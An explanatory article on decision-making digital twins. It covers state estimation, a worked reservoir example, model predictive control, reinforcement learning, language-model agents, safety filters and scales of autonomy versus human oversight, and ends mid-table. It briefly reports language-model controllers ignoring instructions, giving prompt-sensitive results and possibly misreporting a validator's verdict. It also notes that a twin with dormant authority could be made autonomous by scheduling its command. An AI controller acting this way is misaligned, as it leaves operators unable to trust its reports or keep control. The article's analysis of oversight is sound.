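# Digital twins that make decisions: oversight and accountability in socio-technical systems

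## What a digital twin is, and what makes its setting socio-technical

A digital twin is a computer model of one particular real system, such as a jet engine, an office building or a hospital. Data from that system keep the model up to date. People or software use the model to predict what the system will do next, then act on the system based on that prediction. Engineers first applied the idea to machines, and people now also apply it to cities, farms and patients. Some twins carry out their own decisions without waiting for human approval.

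### The parts of a twin

An office building might have a digital twin that controls or advises on its heating. The real system is that particular building, with its own draughts and boiler, rather than office buildings in general. The model might consist of equations for heat flow, statistics fitted to past readings, or both. Thermometers and energy meters send it data. The results then go back to the building, perhaps as a command to a valve or an instruction to the caretaker to turn the heating down at four.

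The US National Academies' *Foundational Research Gaps and Future Directions for Digital Twins* (2024), the report of an expert committee, adapts a 2020 definition of a digital twin from the American Institute of Aeronautics and Astronautics. The committee replaced "asset" with "a natural, engineered, or social system", which extends the definition to cover a city or a hospital. It also required a twin to have predictive capability, meaning that the model can forecast conditions the existing data do not cover. Finally, it added a sentence stating that two-way interaction between the model and the real system is central to the concept, because its hearings had convinced it that this should be explicit.

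The two-way exchange between a twin and its physical counterpart separates it from an ordinary simulation. An architect can simulate a typical office block to decide how thick the insulation should be, then never use the model again. A building's twin has to keep matching the building. If the owner replaces the boiler or lets two floors to a call centre, the existing model is wrong, and engineers have to check it again. The speed of the exchange varies widely. The National Academies mention wind farms, where it can run in real time, and cancer patients, whose doctors update the model after a scan and then plan the treatment.

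Definitions differ on how closely the model must match the real system. In *Digital Twin*, Grieves and Vickers (2017) say the twin fully describes a product "from the micro atomic level to the macro geometrical level". Nobody has data that detailed on a hospital. The National Academies ask only that the model be fit for its purpose, a standard that builders can meet but that requires somebody to decide what to leave out. For example, a twin that controls a building's heating but doesn't model the occupants can save energy while leaving them cold.

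### Models, shadows and twins

Many systems called digital twins lack one of these parts. In *Digital Twin in manufacturing*, Kritzinger, Karner and colleagues (2018) sorted the manufacturing literature into three classes by how tightly each digital object was integrated with its real counterpart. These classes are now commonly used, and the table lists them. Its two car examples come from *Towards a Unifying Reference Model for Digital Twins of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025).

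| Class | Data into the model | Effect back on the real system | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital model | By hand | By hand | A computer-aided design of a car |
| Digital shadow | Automatic | By hand | Speed and mileage on a car's digital dashboard |
| Digital twin | Automatic | Automatic | A building model that adjusts the heating itself |

Kritzinger and colleagues found plenty of work on models and shadows but little on twins, and the terms have been used loosely since. Liu and David (2026), in *Introduction to Digital Twins for the Smart Grid*, remark that people quite often call a shadow a twin, and that some do so knowingly. *Mathematical Modeling of a Cognitive Continuum Digital Shadow for Large-Scale, Cross-Facility Workflows* (2026) concerns computing work spread over several facilities. It describes control of such a system by a twin as highly unlikely, for cybersecurity reasons,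 and therefore models a shadow, though it still uses the word "twin".

Liu and David also exclude thermostats from their definition of a digital twin. A thermostat forms a closed loop because its output changes the room without a person passing it on, but it contains no model of the room. The distinction is less clear for model predictive control, an established engineering technique in which the controller runs a model forward to choose its next move. The National Academies list this technique among the digital twin's precursors.

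The more important disagreement is whether the path back to the real system must be automatic. Kritzinger's scheme requires this. The National Academies accept a path through software, people or both. Bordeleau and van den Brand (2026), in *Missing Dimensions*, go further and argue that automated control is not essential, so a twin that only advises is fully a digital twin.

The number of existing twins depends on which definition is used. *A scoping review of human digital twins in healthcare applications* (Tudor, Shargo and colleagues, 2025) examined 149 studies presented as building or evaluating a digital twin of a patient or of some part of one. Eighteen met the National Academies' definition. In 17 of those the model made recommendations to a person, and in one it acted by itself, through an automated defibrillator, a device that shocks the heart back into rhythm. So about 12% of the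 studies describe a twin on the wider definition and less than 1% on the strict one. The number of distinct models is smaller still, since eight of the 18 studies describe just three models of human metabolism between them. The largest group, 56 studies, consisted of personalised models that nobody updated or used to support a decision. Papers on patient twins often leave the return path out of their definitions too. *Definitions and Characteristics of Patient Digital Twins Being Developed for Clinical Use* covers 80 papers, of which 55 define the term and only eight mention two-way communication. When a hospital announces a digital twin, the public therefore learns very little about what it can do.

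The wider definition works better for questions of oversight. It defines a digital twin as a model of a particular real system, updated with data from that system and used to predict it and guide action on it. A definition based only on technical connections would miss that a caretaker who always follows the instructions in a message has the same effect as an automatic valve. A digital shadow is a model that receives data from the real system automatically but sends no commands back. Under the wider definition, it is also a digital twin once people rely on its forecasts when they act, even if its code has not changed.

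### From spacecraft to hospitals

NASA traces the idea of a digital twin to the Apollo programme. In April 1970 an oxygen tank exploded on Apollo 13 as it travelled to the Moon. *Digital Twins and Living Models at NASA* (Allen, 2021) describes how the agency used several simulators to evaluate the failure and extended a physical model of the spacecraft with digital components, and calls the result the first digital twin. The think tank Antikythera, however, says that NASA "retrofitted an origin story". By its account, engineers in Houston worked across fifteen separate simulation devices until they found a way to make the lunar lander's oxygen last for three people.

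Both accounts can be right. The term "digital twin" came forty years later, and much of the equipment was physical. But the simulators represented one particular damaged spacecraft. Engineers updated them from the crew's reports and could use them to try things that were too risky to try on the spacecraft itself.

Most histories of the digital twin start with a diagram from December 2002. Michael Grieves showed it in a presentation to industry at the University of Michigan, which wanted to set up a centre for product lifecycle management (keeping track of a product from its design to its disposal). The diagram showed a real space and a virtual space, with data flowing from the real to the virtual and information flowing back. According to Grieves and John Vickers of NASA, the idea was then called the Mirrored Spaces Model, and later the Information Mirroring Model, before Grieves adopted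 Vickers's term, "digital twin". NASA included the term in its technology plans around 2010. Early users were aerospace engineers who wanted to know when a given airframe or engine would need repair.

Digital twins then spread to a wider range of systems. Dawkins and Kitchin (2025) trace urban digital twins from the same manufacturing courses to city planning. In air transport, the subject of the twin grew from the engine to the traffic around it. Moscow's Sheremetyevo airport, for example, began work in 2019 on a twin to forecast and plan all of its operations. The National Academies' list of candidates for digital twins includes cities, coastal areas, nuclear reactors and hospital operations.

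The later items on that list differ in kind from the early ones because they involve people. An engine's twin has to represent metal under stress, whereas a twin of hospital operations has to represent nurses, porters, surgeons running late, and patients who come in unexpectedly at night.

### A system made of people and machines

A socio-technical system is one whose behaviour depends on people and organisations as well as on machines. The term grew out of research on English coal mines. In *Some Social and Psychological Consequences of the Longwall Method of Coal-Getting*, Trist and Bamforth (1951) studied the introduction of mechanised longwall working. Miners had previously worked in small groups that organised themselves. The new method split up those groups, which both safety and output had depended on. Trist and Bamforth concluded that designers have to fit the technical and social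 sides to each other. Trist, Higgin and colleagues at the Tavistock Institute in London later applied this approach to pits in North West Durham, where they treated the workers and equipment in each production unit as a single socio-technical system.

If a mining company of the time had owned a digital twin that modelled the machinery and the coal face but not the work groups, the twin would presumably have forecast a good year.

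Adding people to the twin is difficult because they differ from pumps in ways that more data will not fix. One difference is that people react to being monitored, which a pump does not. Grieves and Vickers discuss an example from the sociologist Charles Perrow's work on accidents, in which staff prop open a fire door against the rules. Today, they say, a sensor on the door would set off an alarm, though they concede that people are "incredibly creative in trying to bypass such systems". They still expect computers to reduce this kind of rule-breaking sharply, and they may well be right about doors. But the remaining cases are a serious problem for a twin. If someone tapes a magnet over the sensor, the model shows the door as shut while it is actually open, and every reading looks normal.

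People also disagree. Bordeleau and van den Brand give the example of a smart building whose occupants are not all comfortable at the same temperature. One person's responses change over time, and groups have to negotiate over the space they share. If half of an open-plan office wants 20 degrees and the other half wants 23, better sensors will measure the disagreement more precisely but won't settle it, and a compromise at 21.5 may suit nobody. Somebody has to decide how much each person's comfort counts, because that is not a fact about the building that a model could capture.

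People also have rights, so collecting data about them can require consent in a way that monitoring equipment does not. To manage comfort properly, the building's twin might use heart rates from wearable devices, badge records, and profiles that list disabilities. The National Academies warn that a twin of a person is inherently identifiable and that people may be pressured to provide the data for it. They also describe how such a model can go wrong even when its data are accurate. A patient who does not follow the recommended treatment may be unable to afford the prescription or get time off work. A model that records only non-compliance will mistake the cause, and its next recommendation will probably be no more useful than the last.

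For reasons like these, Bordeleau and van den Brand conclude that the further a twin extends beyond machinery to living things, individual people and groups, the more it should advise rather than control. Their position paper illustrates the claim with a building but does not test it on one. The defibrillator in Tudor's review is hard to reconcile with the broadest form of the claim, since a patient whose heart has stopped cannot weigh a recommendation. The argument is much more convincing when the person concerned is awake, has preferences and could be asked in time.

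### Operators, owners, suppliers and affected people

It therefore matters which people are being discussed. The National Academies cite a scheme with three kinds of stakeholder: the twin's supplier, its user and the user's partners. Each has to be able to trust different things about the twin. The scheme reflects its origins in work on business models, as it leaves out people who never use the twin but live with the results.

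A hospital twin might forecast arrivals and recommend which patient should get which bed. The supplier is the software company that built and maintains the model. The owner is the hospital, which paid for the twin, decides what it is for, and can switch it off. The operator is the person whose job is to supervise the twin or the system it acts on, in this case the bed manager on duty. The affected people are those who bear the results of the twin's decisions, whether or not they use it. They include the patients, even one still waiting in an ambulance outside, and the nurses on whichever ward fills up.

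One person can hold two of these roles. Someone with diabetes who follows a twin's advice on diet both uses it and bears the consequences. The National Academies list the patient, caregivers, a team of clinicians and support staff as people who generate data for a single patient's twin, under rules that remain unclear. The roles are still worth keeping apart, because different people hold the knowledge and the power. The supplier knows what the model assumes about a typical Friday, and the bed manager knows that ward six is two nurses short tonight, but the patient in the ambulance, who has the most to lose, knows neither.

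While the twin only recommends bed assignments, the bed manager makes the decision and can overrule the twin because of ward six. If the hospital gives the same model the authority to assign beds, the sensors, equations and patients stay the same, but the assignments can take effect without the manager's approval.

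## How a twin gets from sensor data to a chosen action

A twin that assigns hospital beds and a twin that opens the gates of a dam choose actions by the same steps. Sensors measure the real system. Software combines their readings with the model's earlier predictions to produce the state estimate, which is the twin's best estimate of the system's current condition, with its uncertainty. The model then predicts the outcome of each available action. A formula scores the predictions, the twin carries out the action with the best score, and the loop starts again with new readings.

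A reservoir is a convenient example because a single number, the water level, describes most of its condition. The reservoir here is fictional, as are its figures. It lies above a town, with farmland along the river between them. An overflow would cause 10 million euros of damage. The twin can open the gates beforehand, which lowers the level by 0.4 m but floods farmland at a cost of 300,000 euros.

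### Updating the state estimate

Before the latest reading, the model puts the level at 10.0 m, with a variance of 0.04. Variance is the average squared error, so its square root gives a typical error, here 0.2 m. The gauge then reads 10.4 m. Waves disturb the gauge, and its variance is also 0.04. Bayes' theorem gives the rule for combining the two:

p(d | o) = p(o | d) × p(d) / p(o)

Here d is a possible water level and o is the gauge reading. The prior, p(d), is the probability the model assigned to that level before the reading. The term p(o | d) is the probability of that reading if the level were d. The left-hand side is the updated probability of each level, and dividing by p(o), the overall probability of the reading, makes these updated probabilities add up to one.

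If both errors are independent and follow the bell-shaped normal distribution, the theorem reduces to a weighted average:

new estimate = m + K × (o − m), where K = v / (v + w)

In this formula, m is the model's estimate, v is its variance and w is the variance of the gauge. K, the gain, sets how far the reading moves the estimate. With equal variances, K is 0.5, so the new estimate is 10.2 m. Its variance is (1 − K) × v, or 0.02, half that of either source. With a poor gauge, whose variance is 0.36, K would be 0.1 and the same reading would move the estimate to only 10.04 m.

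The calculation uses the variances without checking them. If weed clogs the gauge, the reading can be wrong by a metre while the software still lists its variance as 0.04.

Few real systems can be described by a single number, so research on twins of aircraft and bridges distinguishes the physical state, which nobody observes completely, from the digital state, which is the model's representation of it. *Adaptive planning for risk-aware predictive digital twins* (2024) treats both as random variables, alongside the sensor data, the actions and the reward. *Adaptive digital twins for predictive decision-making* (2025) points out that partial and indirect observations give evidence for the digital states that could have produced them, but cannot single one out. For instance, a strain sensor on a wing might give the same reading for a small crack nearby and a larger one further away, so the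 twin should keep both possibilities in its later calculations.

### Predicting and scoring the options

The forecast inflow from the coming rain would raise the reservoir level by 0.6 m, with a variance of 0.07. If the gates stay shut, the expected level is 10.8 m. Variances of independent errors add, so the prediction has a variance of 0.09 and a typical error of 0.3 m. With a release, the expected level is 10.4 m and the uncertainty is the same, assuming the gates let out exactly the intended amount.

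The general form of this step is:

p(d′ | o, u) = the sum, over all d, of p(d′ | d, u) × p(d | o)

The transition model, p(d′ | d, u), gives the chance of moving from level d to level d′ at the next step if the twin takes action u. In *Active Digital Twins via Active Inference* (2025), each action has its own transition model. *A digital twin framework for civil engineering structures* (2023) stores these probabilities in tables. For a bridge, such a table might list the chance that light damage becomes severe with normal traffic and with lorries banned.

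The reservoir overflows at 11.2 m. With the gates shut, the expected level is 0.4 m below that limit, a margin of 1.33 times the typical error. If errors follow a normal distribution, the chance of overflow is 9.1%. Releasing water increases the margin to 0.8 m and reduces the chance to 0.4%.

| Option | Expected level | Risk of overflow | Cost of release | Expected cost of overflow | Total expected cost |
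|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep gates shut | 10.8 m | 9.1% | €0 | €912,000 | €912,000 |
| Release | 10.4 m | 0.4% | €300,000 | €38,000 | €338,000 |

The twin then applies a choice rule:

choose the u that minimises E[C(d′, u)], subject to P(d′ > L) ≤ ε

C is the cost of ending at level d′ after taking action u. E averages this cost over all possible levels, weighted by their probabilities. This average cost is the twin's objective function, the formula that scores possible actions and so defines the twin's goal. The second part of the rule says that the probability P of exceeding the overflow level L must be at most ε, the highest risk the owner accepts. Many papers use a reward to be maximised instead, which is the same rule with the sign reversed.

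The twin releases the water. An owner who set ε at 1% would get the same result without looking at the costs, since keeping the gates shut would exceed that limit.

The twin opens the gates here because it accounts for the uncertainty in its prediction. If it had kept only its best guess of 10.8 m, which is below 11.2 m, it would have left them shut. But in about nine out of ten cases like this, the farmland will flood even though the reservoir would have held. Those floods will seem pointless to the farmers, although the twin will have followed its rule correctly.

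The twin's decision depends as much on the costs of damage as on the water. It would keep the gates shut if the damage to farmland came to more than about 874,000 euros, or if the damage from an overflow came to less than about 3.4 million euros. The people who bear those costs may well dispute the figures.

A twin can also score a risk by its superquantile, which is the average cost over the worst cases, say the worst 5%. The National Academies note that the financial industry widely uses superquantiles, while engineers have been slow to adopt them, partly because some certification standards specify a probability of failure. Scoring by superquantile can reverse the twin's choice. Suppose the farmland damage were 1 million euros. On average cost, the twin would keep the gates shut, at 912,000 euros against 1.04 million for a release. In the worst 5% of cases, though, shut gates always lead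 to an overflow and cost 10 million, while a release costs about 1.8 million, so a twin that scored by superquantile would release. *A digital twin framework for civil engineering structures* instead adjusts caution through the reward, which has one term for the control action and another for the health of the structure. The weight between them makes the twin more cautious or more willing to take risks. Operators should know that weight, because it can decide whether a bridge stays open.

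After the release, the gauge takes another reading. If it reads 10.7 m and the model predicted 10.4 m, the update gives a new estimate of about 10.6 m. The gain is now 0.69 because the forecast was less certain than the gauge reading. The twin uses the new estimate for its next decision.

A twin can also choose what to measure. The National Academies describe a "sense–assimilate–predict–control–steer cycle", in which steering means directing the sensors towards whatever matters most for the decision. In the reservoir example, better measurements could save money. With a perfect forecast, the twin would flood the fields only in the 8.7% of cases where a release prevents an overflow, and the expected cost of this one decision would fall by roughly 270,000 euros, to about 65,000 euros. No such forecast exists, but sending a drone to measure the rain upstream before deciding whether to open the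 gates might be better than opening them immediately, if the result arrives in time.

### From two options to many

With only two options, the twin could score both, but a real dam has several gates that operators adjust over days. Even one gate with ten settings, adjusted hourly for two days, allows 10⁴⁸ different plans. *A Probabilistic Graphical Model Foundation for Enabling Predictive Digital Twins at Scale* (2020) describes this kind of problem for an aircraft whose structural health changes in flight. The twin must choose the series of control inputs, from now until some later time, that maximises the expected future reward. Engineers call this a partially observable Markov decision process, which means a sequence of decisions made when the state can be observed only indirectly.

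Much of industry avoids this problem by not searching. According to *The Evolution of Digital Twins from Reactive to Agentic Systems* (San, Rasheed and colleagues, 2026), twins in process and manufacturing plants have become partly autonomous, but they typically act through fixed rules or proportional-integral-derivative (PID) control. A PID controller corrects an error based on its current size, how much it has accumulated over time and how fast it is changing, without running a model forward. The methods in the next table do use the model, either while choosing an action or beforehand.

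| Method | How it finds an action | What people can inspect | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model predictive control | Searches for a plan at every step | Model, costs, limits and rejected plans | Wrong model, or too short a view ahead |
| Reinforcement learning | Applies a policy learned in simulation | Reward, training scenarios and behaviour in tests | Real conditions differ from the training |
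| Language-model agent | Writes a proposal, often after querying the twin | Instructions, queries and written reasoning | Delay, ignored instructions, sensitivity to wording |

### Model predictive control

Model predictive control keeps the search manageable by planning only a short way ahead. Every hour, an optimisation program might compute the cheapest set of gate movements for the next 48 hours that stays within the limits. The twin carries out only the first hour of that plan, and the program plans again once a new reading has updated the estimate. If the storm turns out weaker than forecast, the next plan closes the gates.

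This method is the easiest of the three to inspect. Engineers have to write down the model, the costs and the limits before the program can run. Afterwards, an investigator can rerun the calculation on the same inputs, see what the rejected plans would have cost, and work out whether the inflow forecast or the price of farmland changed the decision. Inspection becomes harder as the model grows, since a plan for forty dams may depend on thousands of interacting numbers, but an investigator can still check them.

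One typical failure comes from the short horizon. If a controller looks only 48 hours ahead and its objective function gives stored water no value, it can empty the reservoir in April and leave farmers nothing for irrigation in August. Errors in the model cause another failure, because optimisation tends to select actions that the model wrongly scores too favourably.

The limits can also conflict. If the owner allowed an overflow risk of only 0.1%, neither option in the example would qualify, and the program would report that no solution exists while the water kept rising. Engineers have to decide beforehand which limit to relax.

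Computing time also limits which models a twin can use. A detailed model of a river solves the equations of fluid flow at many points on a grid, which can take longer than the decision allows. The National Academies found that trusted, detailed models will often be too slow for a twin's decisions, so builders use faster approximations called surrogates. *Digital Twin AI* (Su, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes neural networks that learn to reproduce the solutions of such equations. The National Academies note that a surrogate has to predict well across the range of possible decisions as well as possible states. If it was trained on twenty years of ordinary operation, its data won't include every gate being open at once, which might be the plan under consideration. Their committee also considers surrogate modeling mature for problems without uncertainty, but still a challenge for uncertain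 ones at the scale of a large twin.

### Policies learned in simulation

Reinforcement learning does most of its computation in advance, by training a policy, which is a rule that gives an action for every state estimate. During training, the policy controls a simulated reservoir through thousands of simulated storms. After each action, the simulator returns a new water level and a reward or penalty, and a learning algorithm adjusts the policy so that actions with good results become more likely. Once trained, the policy can respond almost instantly because it doesn't have to compare plans.

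In this method, the twin often serves as a training environment. *A Probabilistic Digital Twin of UK En Route Airspace* (Pepper, Keane and colleagues, 2026) describes a twin of the airspace that the London Area Control Centre manages, built using records of more than 20 million flights. The team intends it for developing and testing software agents that direct aircraft, and it does not direct real aircraft itself. Reinforcement learning needs many thousands of simulated hours, so the twin runs at up to 200 times real speed and can simulate a thousand hours of traffic in as little as five hours.

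Pepper and colleagues also point out that if simulated aircraft always climb in exactly the same way, an agent learns those exact paths and may perform badly in real traffic. Their twin therefore draws each climb and descent at random from patterns in past flights, within limits set by the physics of the aircraft. It gives the agents a wind forecast but moves the aircraft with a "true" wind that the agents cannot see. Simulated pilots take time to respond and can misunderstand instructions. These features make the training more realistic, but it can still only prepare a policy for the kinds of surprise that somebody put into the simulator.

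*MARLIN* (2025) tested a group of learning agents in a year-long simulation of water systems that included 18 reservoirs in the Colorado River Basin and 31 dams on the Columbia. The test data came from 2024 and covered flash floods, a drought and emergency changes to water rights. In one version the agents worked with a fixed reward, and in another a language model changed the reward's weights as events developed. During a simulated winter storm, the version with the language model recovered 23% faster than systems that reacted only after the event. The result is promising, but recovery was measured only in simulation. Because the language model can change the objective function in the middle of a storm, anyone who later wants to know why a gate opened needs the weights used at that time.

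The policy is usually a large set of numbers in a neural network. Engineers can read the reward and the list of training scenarios, and they can test the policy as often as they like, but no part of the network corresponds to a line such as "farmland: 300,000 euros". If the policy opens the gates unexpectedly, an investigator can vary the inputs and see how the output changes, but this may not reveal the cause.

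A twin adds a further difficulty because it keeps changing. When engineers update the model after a landslide narrows the river, a model predictive controller uses the new version at its next calculation, but a trained policy still reflects the old river until somebody retrains it. Continual updates widen the gap that the National Academies see between the theoretical guarantees for reinforcement learning, which hold in simplified settings, and methods that work in practice.

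### Language-model agents that query the twin

A language model generates text in response to text. It becomes an agent when software lets its output trigger searches, calculations or commands. *Integrating Large Language Model Agents with Digital Twins for Industrial Autonomous Systems* (Xia, 2026), a doctoral thesis from Stuttgart, describes a twin that gives such an agent a representation of the system, including current sensor readings and a description of the parts. The twin also provides services, which are functions the agent can call. Software combines the task, this information and standing instructions into a prompt, then converts the model's reply into a command in a fixed format.

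At the reservoir, the agent might receive an order to protect the town while saving water for August. It would request the current level, call the forecasting service once for each option, get risks of 9.1% and 0.4%, and return a gate setting. Its advantage is that it can also use information that the equations don't include, such as an email saying that gate two has jammed.

Vyas and Mercangöz (2025), in *Autonomous Control Leveraging LLMs*, tested a system of this kind on two small laboratory heaters. A fan blew on one of them, and the agent had to keep their average temperature at a target. In the general design, the agent proposes an action, a twin simulates it, and a validator checks the result. If the validator rejects the action, another component rewrites the prompt to include the reasons and the agent tries again. After a set number of failures, control passes to a cautious fallback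 policy or a human operator.

The paper describes the control as similar to that of a classical PID controller, but PID control had a lower average error in its experiments. On simulated heaters, the average error was 0.62 degrees with the language model GPT-3.5 and 0.21 with PID control. The gap was narrower on the real heaters, at 1.03 against 0.76. The experiment also did not test the handover to a fallback. When the heater agent ran out of attempts, the system applied the best action found so far.

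The written reasoning made some of the errors easy to find. In one case, the model gave both heaters equal power although one was already hotter. In another, it ignored the heat escaping into the room, and its temperature predictions drifted to 3.3 degrees too high after 30 seconds. These were old models even in 2025, and current ones are far better at physics and arithmetic. Delay is harder to dismiss. On the real equipment, an answer took 34 seconds on average, and the heaters kept running in the meantime, so the temperatures in the prompt no longer matched the real ones. That often led to more rejected proposals and even longer waits. A 34-second delay hardly matters for a reservoir, but it could matter a great deal for two aircraft on converging paths.

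More recent work suggests a different weakness, that language models used as controllers can be sensitive to how their prompts are worded. *From Rule-based to Agentic* (November 2026) put four language models in control of simulated city drains over ten rainfall events. The choice of model made little difference, and a statistical test could not distinguish their results, though ten storms would reveal only fairly large differences. Replacing words in the prompts with synonyms did change performance, by amounts that varied between storms, whereas renaming a variable in a model predictive controller should not change how it operates the gates.

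People therefore have to test and record the wording too. An inspector can read the prompt, the agent's queries and the twin's replies, which are solid evidence of what information the agent had. The agent's explanation is weaker evidence because, although it reads like a colleague's account of a decision, the stated reasons may not be what produced the answer.

One response is to give the language model less to do. *Community HydroAgent* (2026) uses one to coordinate the work around a flood forecast, from set-up to publishing the bulletin. Separate software runs the hydrological calculations, and human forecasters review the work at fixed points. This division seems sensible, since a language model adds little to calculations that ordinary code can do reliably.

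Agents can also influence decisions without selecting any actions, for example by setting the model parameters that every later forecast depends on. *HydroAgent* (2026) tested nine leading language-model agents at calibrating a flood model used by the US National Weather Service, which means adjusting its parameters until simulated river flows match measured ones. The researchers then trained a much smaller model to do the calibration, using 2,576 examples of expert calibration and feedback from the simulator.

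### Safety filters

Any of these methods can produce a bad command, so engineers often put a safety filter between the twin and the machinery. The filter is a simpler, separately checked component that blocks or replaces actions outside set limits. For the reservoir, it could be a small controller at the dam with two rules. It never lets the gates open so fast that the river rises more than half a metre in an hour, and it starts a release by itself if the reservoir level passes 11.1 m. Engineers can test two rules far more thoroughly than a weather-driven model or a neural network.

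In a laboratory bottling line in Ecuador, a controller separate from the digital twin has final control over the equipment. Jessica Ortiz, Víctor Andaluz and Marlon Llamuca of the Universidad de las Fuerzas Armadas ESPE built the line with Christian Carvajal of the Universidad Tecnológica Indoamérica. They published their study in *The International Journal of Advanced Manufacturing Technology* on 26 September 2026. *Digital twin lets operators supervise bottling equipment in laboratory test* (Nordqvist, 2026) describes the study. The equipment moved bottles along a conveyor, positioned them and filled them. A programmable logic controller, an industrial computer that reads sensors and switches motors and pumps, ran the sequence.

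The twin showed the line as a moving three-dimensional scene. Operators could use it to request a start, a stop, a reset or a change of settings. The controller assessed each request through its own programmed logic before changing anything. The twin then showed the equipment's new state. Operators completed 99 of 100 such cycles, in 302 milliseconds on average. Sending the command took 42 milliseconds, and the equipment took 180 milliseconds to respond. In a separate measurement, updating the virtual scene took 78 milliseconds.

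So the controller's authority did not make the system noticeably slow. The reliability figure is less certain, because one failure in 100 attempts is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 5%, which would be poor for an emergency stop. The figure also measures only whether commands got through and their results came back. Testing how well the controller refuses dangerous commands would require sending it some. People issued every request, so the study tested the route from a twin to a machine but not the twin's own decisions. The team proposes further trials with several controllers, longer running times, disturbed networks and industrial operators.

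Nordqvist also compares the twin with a conventional control screen. The 26 participants, all students, worked about as fast with the twin, made fewer errors and found the work less demanding. But everyone had used the conventional screen first, so practice may explain some of the improvement.

A filter is independent of the twin only if its parts are. In the heater experiment by Vyas and Mercangöz, a validation tool checked whether the proposed power was within range, but the published prompts show that a second language model relayed the tool's answer as "true" or "false". A few lines of ordinary code could have blocked an out-of-range command directly, without the risk of a model misreporting the result. Sharing a sensor also reduces independence. If the reservoir's filter reads the same clogged gauge as the twin, both will act on the same wrong level.

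Blocking an action can be dangerous too. A bottling line can usually stop safely, but a reservoir keeps filling during a storm. The filter at the dam therefore needs a safe action to replace any it rejects. Someone has to work out what that action is for each situation, including those where the town and the farmland cannot both stay dry.

Even a perfect filter checks commands only against its limits. The controller that puts no value on stored water might order a modest release every day from April onwards. Each release would be slow enough for the river and would keep the level well below 11.1 m, so the filter would pass them all, even though together they would empty the reservoir by August.

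## When the twin, and not a person, makes the decision

In the reservoir example, the twin calculates that a release costs less than the risk of an overflow, and the gates open. The example leaves out the engineer on duty, who may have asked for the calculation, approved the release, had half a minute to cancel it, or been asleep. The model and the formula are the same in all these cases, so nobody can tell from them alone who made the decision.

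### Four questions about a decision

In most cases, you can tell whether the twin or a person makes the decision by asking who proposes the action, who selects it, who can stop it, and how long they have to do so. The table gives the answers for four ways of running the same dam.

| Arrangement | Proposes | Selects | Can stop it | Time to stop it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer asks for a forecast, then decides | Engineer | Engineer | Engineer | Until the engineer gives the command |
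| Twin recommends a release and waits for approval | Twin | Engineer | Engineer | As long as the storm allows |
| Twin announces a release, then carries it out | Twin | Twin | Engineer | 30 seconds |
| Twin opens the gates at once | Twin | Twin | Nobody beforehand | None |

The twin makes the decision if it selects the action and the action takes effect without anyone having to agree. By this definition, the engineer decides when the twin only forecasts or recommends, and the twin decides in the other two arrangements. If someone can cancel the release, that person supervises the twin, but the twin still makes the decision. The twin also still decides when a safety filter constrains it, because the filter only applies limits that people set in advance.

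Who proposes the action matters even when a person makes the final choice. *Trans-Domain Digital Twin* (2026) describes "prescriptive" twins, which compare possible interventions, check them against limits and a cost function, and recommend one. By the time the recommendation reaches the engineer, the software has discarded most alternatives. The engineer can refuse a recommended full release but may never think of opening one gate halfway.

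The time a person has to intervene depends on the real system as well as on any countdown in the software. An engineer who disagrees with a release of water can close the gates after ten minutes, when most of the farmland may still be dry, but nobody can undo a shock from a defibrillator.

### Autonomy, authority and ability

People use "autonomous" both for a twin that acts without being asked and for one that has permission to act. *Cognitive Digital Twins* (Bonagiri, Sepúlveda-Arias and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes authority, which is what a twin has permission to do, from autonomy, which is whether it starts things by itself or waits for an instruction. The paper is about twins that model how a particular person thinks, in order to predict that person's reactions or act on their behalf.

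The distinction between autonomy and authority applies to dams too. A twin that monitors the weather all night and wakes the engineer with a recommendation has high autonomy and low authority. A twin that is allowed to open every gate, but only when the engineer types a command, has low autonomy and high authority. Bonagiri and colleagues call this second combination "dormant delegated power". It deserves more attention than it probably gets, because somebody could make the twin fully autonomous by scheduling a task that types the command.

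They recommend giving a twin authority only for stated purposes, in a form that people can inspect and withdraw. In one of their fictional cases, a designer named Maya has a twin that drafts her emails. The twin should not start accepting contracts without separate authorisation.

A twin also needs the ability to act. David and Bork (2024), in *Infonomics of Autonomous Digital Twins*, introduced classes of twin that take this into account. As Liu and David explain them, a human-supervised twin can control the real system but isn't allowed to, while a human-actuated twin has no means of controlling it and issues work orders to people instead. The owner of a human-supervised twin can therefore make it autonomous in an afternoon by changing a permission, but a human-actuated twin would first need motors, cabling and a budget.

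### How the main scales compare

The most common scale ranks digital twins by capability, from monitoring through prediction and recommendation to automatic control. San and colleagues use a version with six levels, from 0 for a design drawing with no live data to 5 for an autonomous twin. They place weather models at level 3, although these are among the most sophisticated twins, because the models forecast the weather but do not change it.

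Aviation has a scale based on the relationship between the software and the person using it. The European Union's aviation safety regulator, EASA (2026), distinguishes four levels of AI:

- **Level 0:** AI gathers and analyses information automatically, with no link to decision-making.
- **Level 1:** AI helps a person to gather information, analyse it or decide.
- **Level 2:** AI takes decisions or actions automatically, under human oversight.
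- **Level 3:** AI runs operations with limited or no human intervention in real time.

The twin therefore starts to make its own decisions at Level 2. EASA's *Artificial Intelligence Concept Paper Issue 2* (2024) gives guidance for Levels 1 and 2. For Level 3, EASA (2026) published a proposal in June that explores operations in which the human user is remote or absent, and took comments on it until 12 August.

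*Agentic Digital Twins* (Burr, Enzer and colleagues, 2026) classifies twins along three dimensions. The first is agency, the capacity to decide and act. Agency is external when it belongs to a person or a separate AI agent that consults the twin, internal when it belongs to software that is part of the twin, and distributed when it is spread over several components so that no single one decides. The second dimension is coupling, the connection between the twin and the real system. Coupling is loose when updates are occasional, tight when the exchange is continuous, and "constitutive" when the twin helps to define what the real system is. The third is whether and how the model changes. A static model stays the same, an adaptive model adjusts its own parameters, and a reconstructive model creates new categories for describing the system.

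Three options on each of three dimensions give 27 configurations. Burr and colleagues name nine of them, and suggest treating the most extreme as science fiction. Three of the others are useful here:

- **Tool** (external, loose, static): A hospital consultant queries a twin of a patient's heart when choosing between surgery and drugs. The consultant makes the decision.
- **Active Steering** (internal, tight, adaptive): A factory's twin adjusts the machines itself to raise output, and learns from the results.
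- **Governor** (internal, constitutive, adaptive): The factory's twin also determines what counts as good work. Workers become "productivity units", and the factory changes to suit the twin's measurements until those measurements confirm that it is running well, a risk that Burr and colleagues call performative lock-in.

They consider the Governor achievable with current technology and see hints of it in software that companies use to manage workers.

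Unlike the other scales, the taxonomy accounts for the power a twin can gain over a factory through what it measures, even if it makes no more decisions than before. But none of its dimensions records whether a person can veto the twin's decisions, so a twin that adjusts the machines at once could have the same three coordinates as one that gives the foreman a minute to object. It is also hard to see what evidence would show that coupling had become constitutive.

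| Scale | What it sorts by | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
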